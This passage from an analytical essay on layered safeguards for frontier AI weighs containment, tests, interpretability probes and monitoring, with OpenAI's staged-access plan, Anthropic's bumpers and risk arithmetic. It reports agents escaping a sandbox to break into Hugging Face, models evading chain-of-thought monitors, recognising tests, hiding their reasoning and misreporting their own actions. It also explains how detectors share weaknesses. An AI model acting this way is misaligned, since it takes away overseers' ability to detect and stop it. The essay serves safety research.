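| Rising capability | The model finds flaws that its builders missed | The model recognises more tests | The model may get better at evading detectors |
| Common test infrastructure | One faulty service opens a way out | An agent can alter the records that testers judge | The same agent can alter or block the readings |
| Haste | Nobody checks every connection | Testers run fewer and cruder tests | Auditors run out of time |
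| Training that rewards passing the detector | Little direct effect | The model learns to pass the tests | The model learns to produce clean readings |

Rising capability is probably the most important of these. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system's kernel and built working attacks on them. Astra's system card also recorded a substantial decline in how well monitors could learn from the model's chain of thought. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also reached the Critical level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in the AI newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's card for that model, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, more success at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Within a few months, containment had to hold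 against more capable models, while evaluations and chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable as evidence about them.

The newsletter concludes that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters. That conclusion is stronger than a result from "some tests" can support, and the newsletter allows that monitors might still catch particular acts of sabotage when they can see actions as well as reasoning. The decline also concerns written reasoning, which doesn't imply that activations are getting harder to read. Inspection of internals may therefore be less exposed to this common cause than behavioural tests are.

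In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a check on this cause. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well developers can monitor the model. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at attacking its container without its perplexity reaching the next level, which is presumably why the proposal also uses other tests.

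OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models, so safeguards would improve as models become more dangerous. This could work, but a defender trained by the same company on similar data may overlook the same flaws as the attacker. A monitor from another developer would be more independent, though probably harder to arrange for an unreleased model.

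Shared infrastructure is easier to fix, because engineers can separate the layers. A safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues cite gives the example goal "no single failure shall cause loss of life". OpenAI's August changes to its research network follow a similar rule for compromised services. Logs also need to be kept separate from the agent, because testers can't learn much from a log that the agent was able to edit. OpenAI now recommends storing logs where nobody can overwrite them.

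The switch that stops a run can share a fault with the run. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the September run's failure to stop automatically led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. OpenAI then built a central system called Control Room. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) reports that every research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. Within 35 seconds of Control Room marking a job as terminated, the model can no longer produce output for it. Many people write the code for individual jobs, and it changes often, so OpenAI moved the stop out of that code and into the few programs that serve all the models.

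If Control Room goes down, every request fails, so an outage halts research but leaves no model running unchecked. This removes one common cause of failure, and OpenAI can measure the research time lost. It doesn't help when somebody wrongly decides to let a job continue. Because all stops now pass through one service, a flaw there would affect every job at once, so the service deserves more testing than any single sandbox.

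Haste is hard to prevent by technical means because it comes from competition and deadlines. OpenAI's monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a company in a hurry can skip both monitoring and connection checks at once to save money and time. OpenAI argues that common standards would let careful companies continue without a competitive disadvantage, but its proposal leaves open how to enforce them.

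Outside assessors have their own schedules and assumptions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside OpenAI, with Goodfire analysing models during training runs. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people there for four months, whereas it had three days to test Astra before release. The extra time makes rushed testing less likely. The arrangement does less to reduce the risk from shared infrastructure, because the assessors depend on OpenAI for the models, data and monitoring systems they examine. OpenAI can also ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

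Training a model to pass a detector makes the detector's evidence less reliable but doesn't weaken containment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports two recommendations from OpenAI. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that scores well. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and block further progress if the rate exceeds a set threshold. However, a developer who keeps adjusting the training until stated awareness falls below the threshold may end up with a model that still recognises tests but no longer mentions them. Dung and Mai raise the same concern about training a model on readings of its internal states, which might make it deceive more effectively.

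If the tests and the interpretability probe both give falsely clean results, the developer has a reason to loosen the sandbox, and containment can then fail too. Joint failure rates measured with the sandbox in place can therefore underestimate the risk after it is loosened.

### How the layers help one another

The same dependence is useful when a layer is working. Interpretability readings are most informative when an agent is using tools it has a reason to misuse, but collecting them then would be reckless without strong barriers. Containment makes this safer, which is why Beren Millidge wanted researchers to scan models while they run inside a secure box. Containment also lets researchers deliberately make a model more dangerous in experiments, for example by suppressing its suspicion that it is being tested.

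Inspection also helps researchers judge how much to trust a week without incident in the sandbox. That week is stronger evidence of safety if the model behaves just as well when researchers suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, and weaker evidence if it behaves worse, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. Suppression may be incomplete, however. A study listed on OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page found that a model's reasoning about oversight and rewards seems to rely on more than one mechanism, so removing one could leave the others working.

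Behavioural tests provide cases for checking inspection methods. When a model visibly cheats, researchers can see whether the detector responded at the time, and each miss is a known gap.

Monitoring joins the layers during the run itself. Activation probes now serve in live monitoring of AI agents, alongside systems that read their reasoning and actions, so the same kind of reading that supplies evidence can also set off a stop. Together, the barriers and the monitor prevent harm if

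D + R < T

where D is the time needed to detect the problem, R is the time needed to respond, and T is how long the agent takes to do serious harm after it starts. Better monitoring reduces D and a reliable switch reduces R. Containment increases T even when it eventually fails, so a barrier that only delays an agent is still useful if somebody is watching.

OpenAI has published a rough test of this. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's rules from August give staff 30 minutes to show that the most serious kind of alert is false, or they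 must pause the activity. The run would then have ended roughly an hour after the escape.

That is a comfortable margin, but OpenAI built the system in response to this incident, so success on it is weaker evidence than success on a new one. The agents also had 30 hours of work left to do. An agent that needed only 20 minutes would finish before the procedure could stop it, even if each part worked well. As models get faster, T falls, and a response time that was adequate last year may become too slow.

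### Widening access in stages

If no layer is reliable alone, a developer can give a model more access gradually and check the layers at each step. OpenAI set out such a plan in November 2026. The plan has three stages, which rely to different degrees on four layers of protection: alignment of the model, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring.

| Stage | Access | What OpenAI relies on most |
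|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes and virtual machines, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model with wider internet access, workplace chat, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Outside people and organisations use it | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

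A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during the development of a model with a Critical capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The order makes sense, because alignment is least certain during training and a product can't be useful if it stays sealed off. But the plan relies most on alignment at the stages where misjudging it would do the most damage, and the evidence for alignment comes largely from earlier stages. If a concealing model fools the sandbox tests, it passes the review and also weakens the layer that the next stage depends on. Reviewers therefore also have to estimate how likely a concealing model would have been to pass.

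OpenAI's plan uses interpretability to supply evidence about alignment and signals for monitoring, not as a separate layer. A fault in one interpretability method could therefore weaken two layers that look independent.

A developer must also be willing to cancel a release when a model fails its tests. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it had become worse in two respects. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The decision shows that OpenAI will act on a failed test. But behavioural tests are good at finding visible faults like these, so the case provides little evidence about how the process would handle a model that passed by hiding its faults.

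### Bumpers and safety cases

OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's bumpers essay, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, also centres on going back to an earlier point in training after a failed test. The developer audits the model at several points during training, using many methods in parallel, including interpretability and tests that provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, and tries again. Monitoring after release provides more chances to catch a problem and return to training.

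Anthropic doesn't expect any single detector to be reliable, but expects half a dozen well-built ones together to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in models of roughly human ability. One reason it gives is that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment developers had seen. This is weaker support than it sounds, because it leaves out any misalignment that nobody noticed.

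The expectation also depends on the detectors failing independently. If they do, six detectors that each miss 20% of dangerous models would all miss the same model in about one case in 16,000. If some shared weakness defeats all six in 2% of cases, they would all miss at least 2% of dangerous models, more than 300 times as many. Adding a seventh detector with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

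Repetition makes this worse, as Anthropic acknowledges, because each round of retraining selects slightly for models that evade the detectors. Anthropic thinks that a developer with a full set of excellent detectors might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while one with two or three might be in trouble after a few rounds. Arithmetic supports this if the detectors are independent. Suppose that every attempt produces a dangerous model. With two detectors that each miss 20%, there is a 34% chance that at least one of ten models will pass. With six, the chance is about 6% after a thousand attempts. With the shared weakness, however, it reaches 50% after about 35 attempts.

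Anthropic wants researchers who know all the detectors to try to build models that evade every one of them. This tests the detectors better than checking them one at a time, because it can reveal weaknesses they share. If the researchers fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, since they can try only a few of the possible misaligned models. Anthropic also limits the proposal to models that do not reason far better than people, because past that point both the detectors and the retraining may stop working.

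OpenAI's approach puts more weight on a written argument. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company wants structured safety documents of some kind before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

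The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, along with how to run the work and investigate incidents. Some of them address causes that could make several layers fail together. Under the guidelines, developers should attack their sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run, so that the test uses a current attacker. They should also test every service the model could touch, because a flaw in a minor service can undo the rest of the containment. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use by staff or customers. But they already have some practical effect, since OpenAI requires every research job that runs agents to be linked to an approved safety case.

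Anthropic says that its bumpers strategy largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety because the science won't be ready in time. A safety case must still make such an argument, so it has to include assumptions such as "these two layers fail independently" where critics can find them. But a long document can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. The two approaches can work together. A series of audits would supply much of the evidence for a safety case, and the safety case would have to include the number of retraining rounds before the clean result, which the audit alone would not reveal.

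### A decision to widen access

A developer might train a coding agent in an offline sandbox and then want to let its staff use it. The agent would be able to read and change the company's code and would have filtered internet access. To decide whether to allow this, the developer needs different evidence from each layer.

| Layer | Evidence it should supply | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
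| Containment | Attackers with inside knowledge, at least as capable as the agent, fail to get from the new set-up to the weights, passwords or logs | A clean record in the old offline sandbox |
| Behavioural tests | The agent rarely exceeds its permissions on realistic copies of staff tasks | Good scores on tests that it often recognises |
| Inspection | Good behaviour continues when researchers suppress suspicion of a test, and the method finds concealment planted in copies of this model | A clean reading from a detector used in training |
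| Monitoring | In staged incidents, staff stop the agent before it could do serious harm | Alerts that nobody has to act on |

In its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert oversight, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning about it would be detectable. The question about training belongs in the decision as well, because it concerns a common cause rather than any one layer. The other findings depend on detectability, since finding no subversion during internal use means very little if subversion is hard to detect.

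The developer then has to combine the evidence. Assume again that a clean reading from a probe that catches 80% of concealing models has lowered the estimated probability of concealment from 5% to 1.1%. Assume also that a concealing model would make one serious attempt at harm, that the remaining barriers would fail to stop 30% of such attempts, and that monitoring and response would fail to stop 20%. If these failures are independent, the chance of serious harm is about 1 in 1,600. This is below the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000 for internal use, so the proposal appears to pass.

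But if the monitoring system looks closely only at activity flagged by the same probe that gave the clean reading, a concealing model that passed the inspection would probably pass the monitoring too. In the worst case, monitoring misses everything that matters, and the risk rises to about 1 in 300. The table shows how the result changes with narrower access and less favourable assumptions. The barriers are assumed to miss 5% of attempts when the agent has no internet access, and 1% when it works on copies of the code with no network at all.

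| Access | Assumptions | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Live code and internet | All layers independent | 1 in 1,600 |
| Live code and internet | Monitoring adds nothing | 1 in 300 |
| Live code, no internet | Monitoring adds nothing | 1 in 1,900 |
| Live code, no internet | Monitoring adds nothing, and the probe catches only 20% | 1 in 500 |
| Copies of code, no network | Monitoring adds nothing, and the probe catches only 20% | 1 in 2,400 |

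Only the narrowest access stays within the limit under the pessimistic assumptions, so on this evidence the developer should start there. The developer could justify the next step by adding monitoring that doesn't depend on the inspection probe and by testing the probe on planted cases that resemble real concealment. Independent monitoring would make the favourable figures for monitoring more believable, and the planted cases would help settle whether the probe catches 80% or 20% of concealment. The developer can add the monitoring fairly quickly, but the planted cases may take much longer because nobody has a confirmed example of a concealing model to copy.

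If the developer retrains the model, the earlier probe readings and behavioural results no longer apply to it, and the developer has to redo the calculation. Similarly, the earlier evidence about containment no longer applies after a new tool or connection is added.
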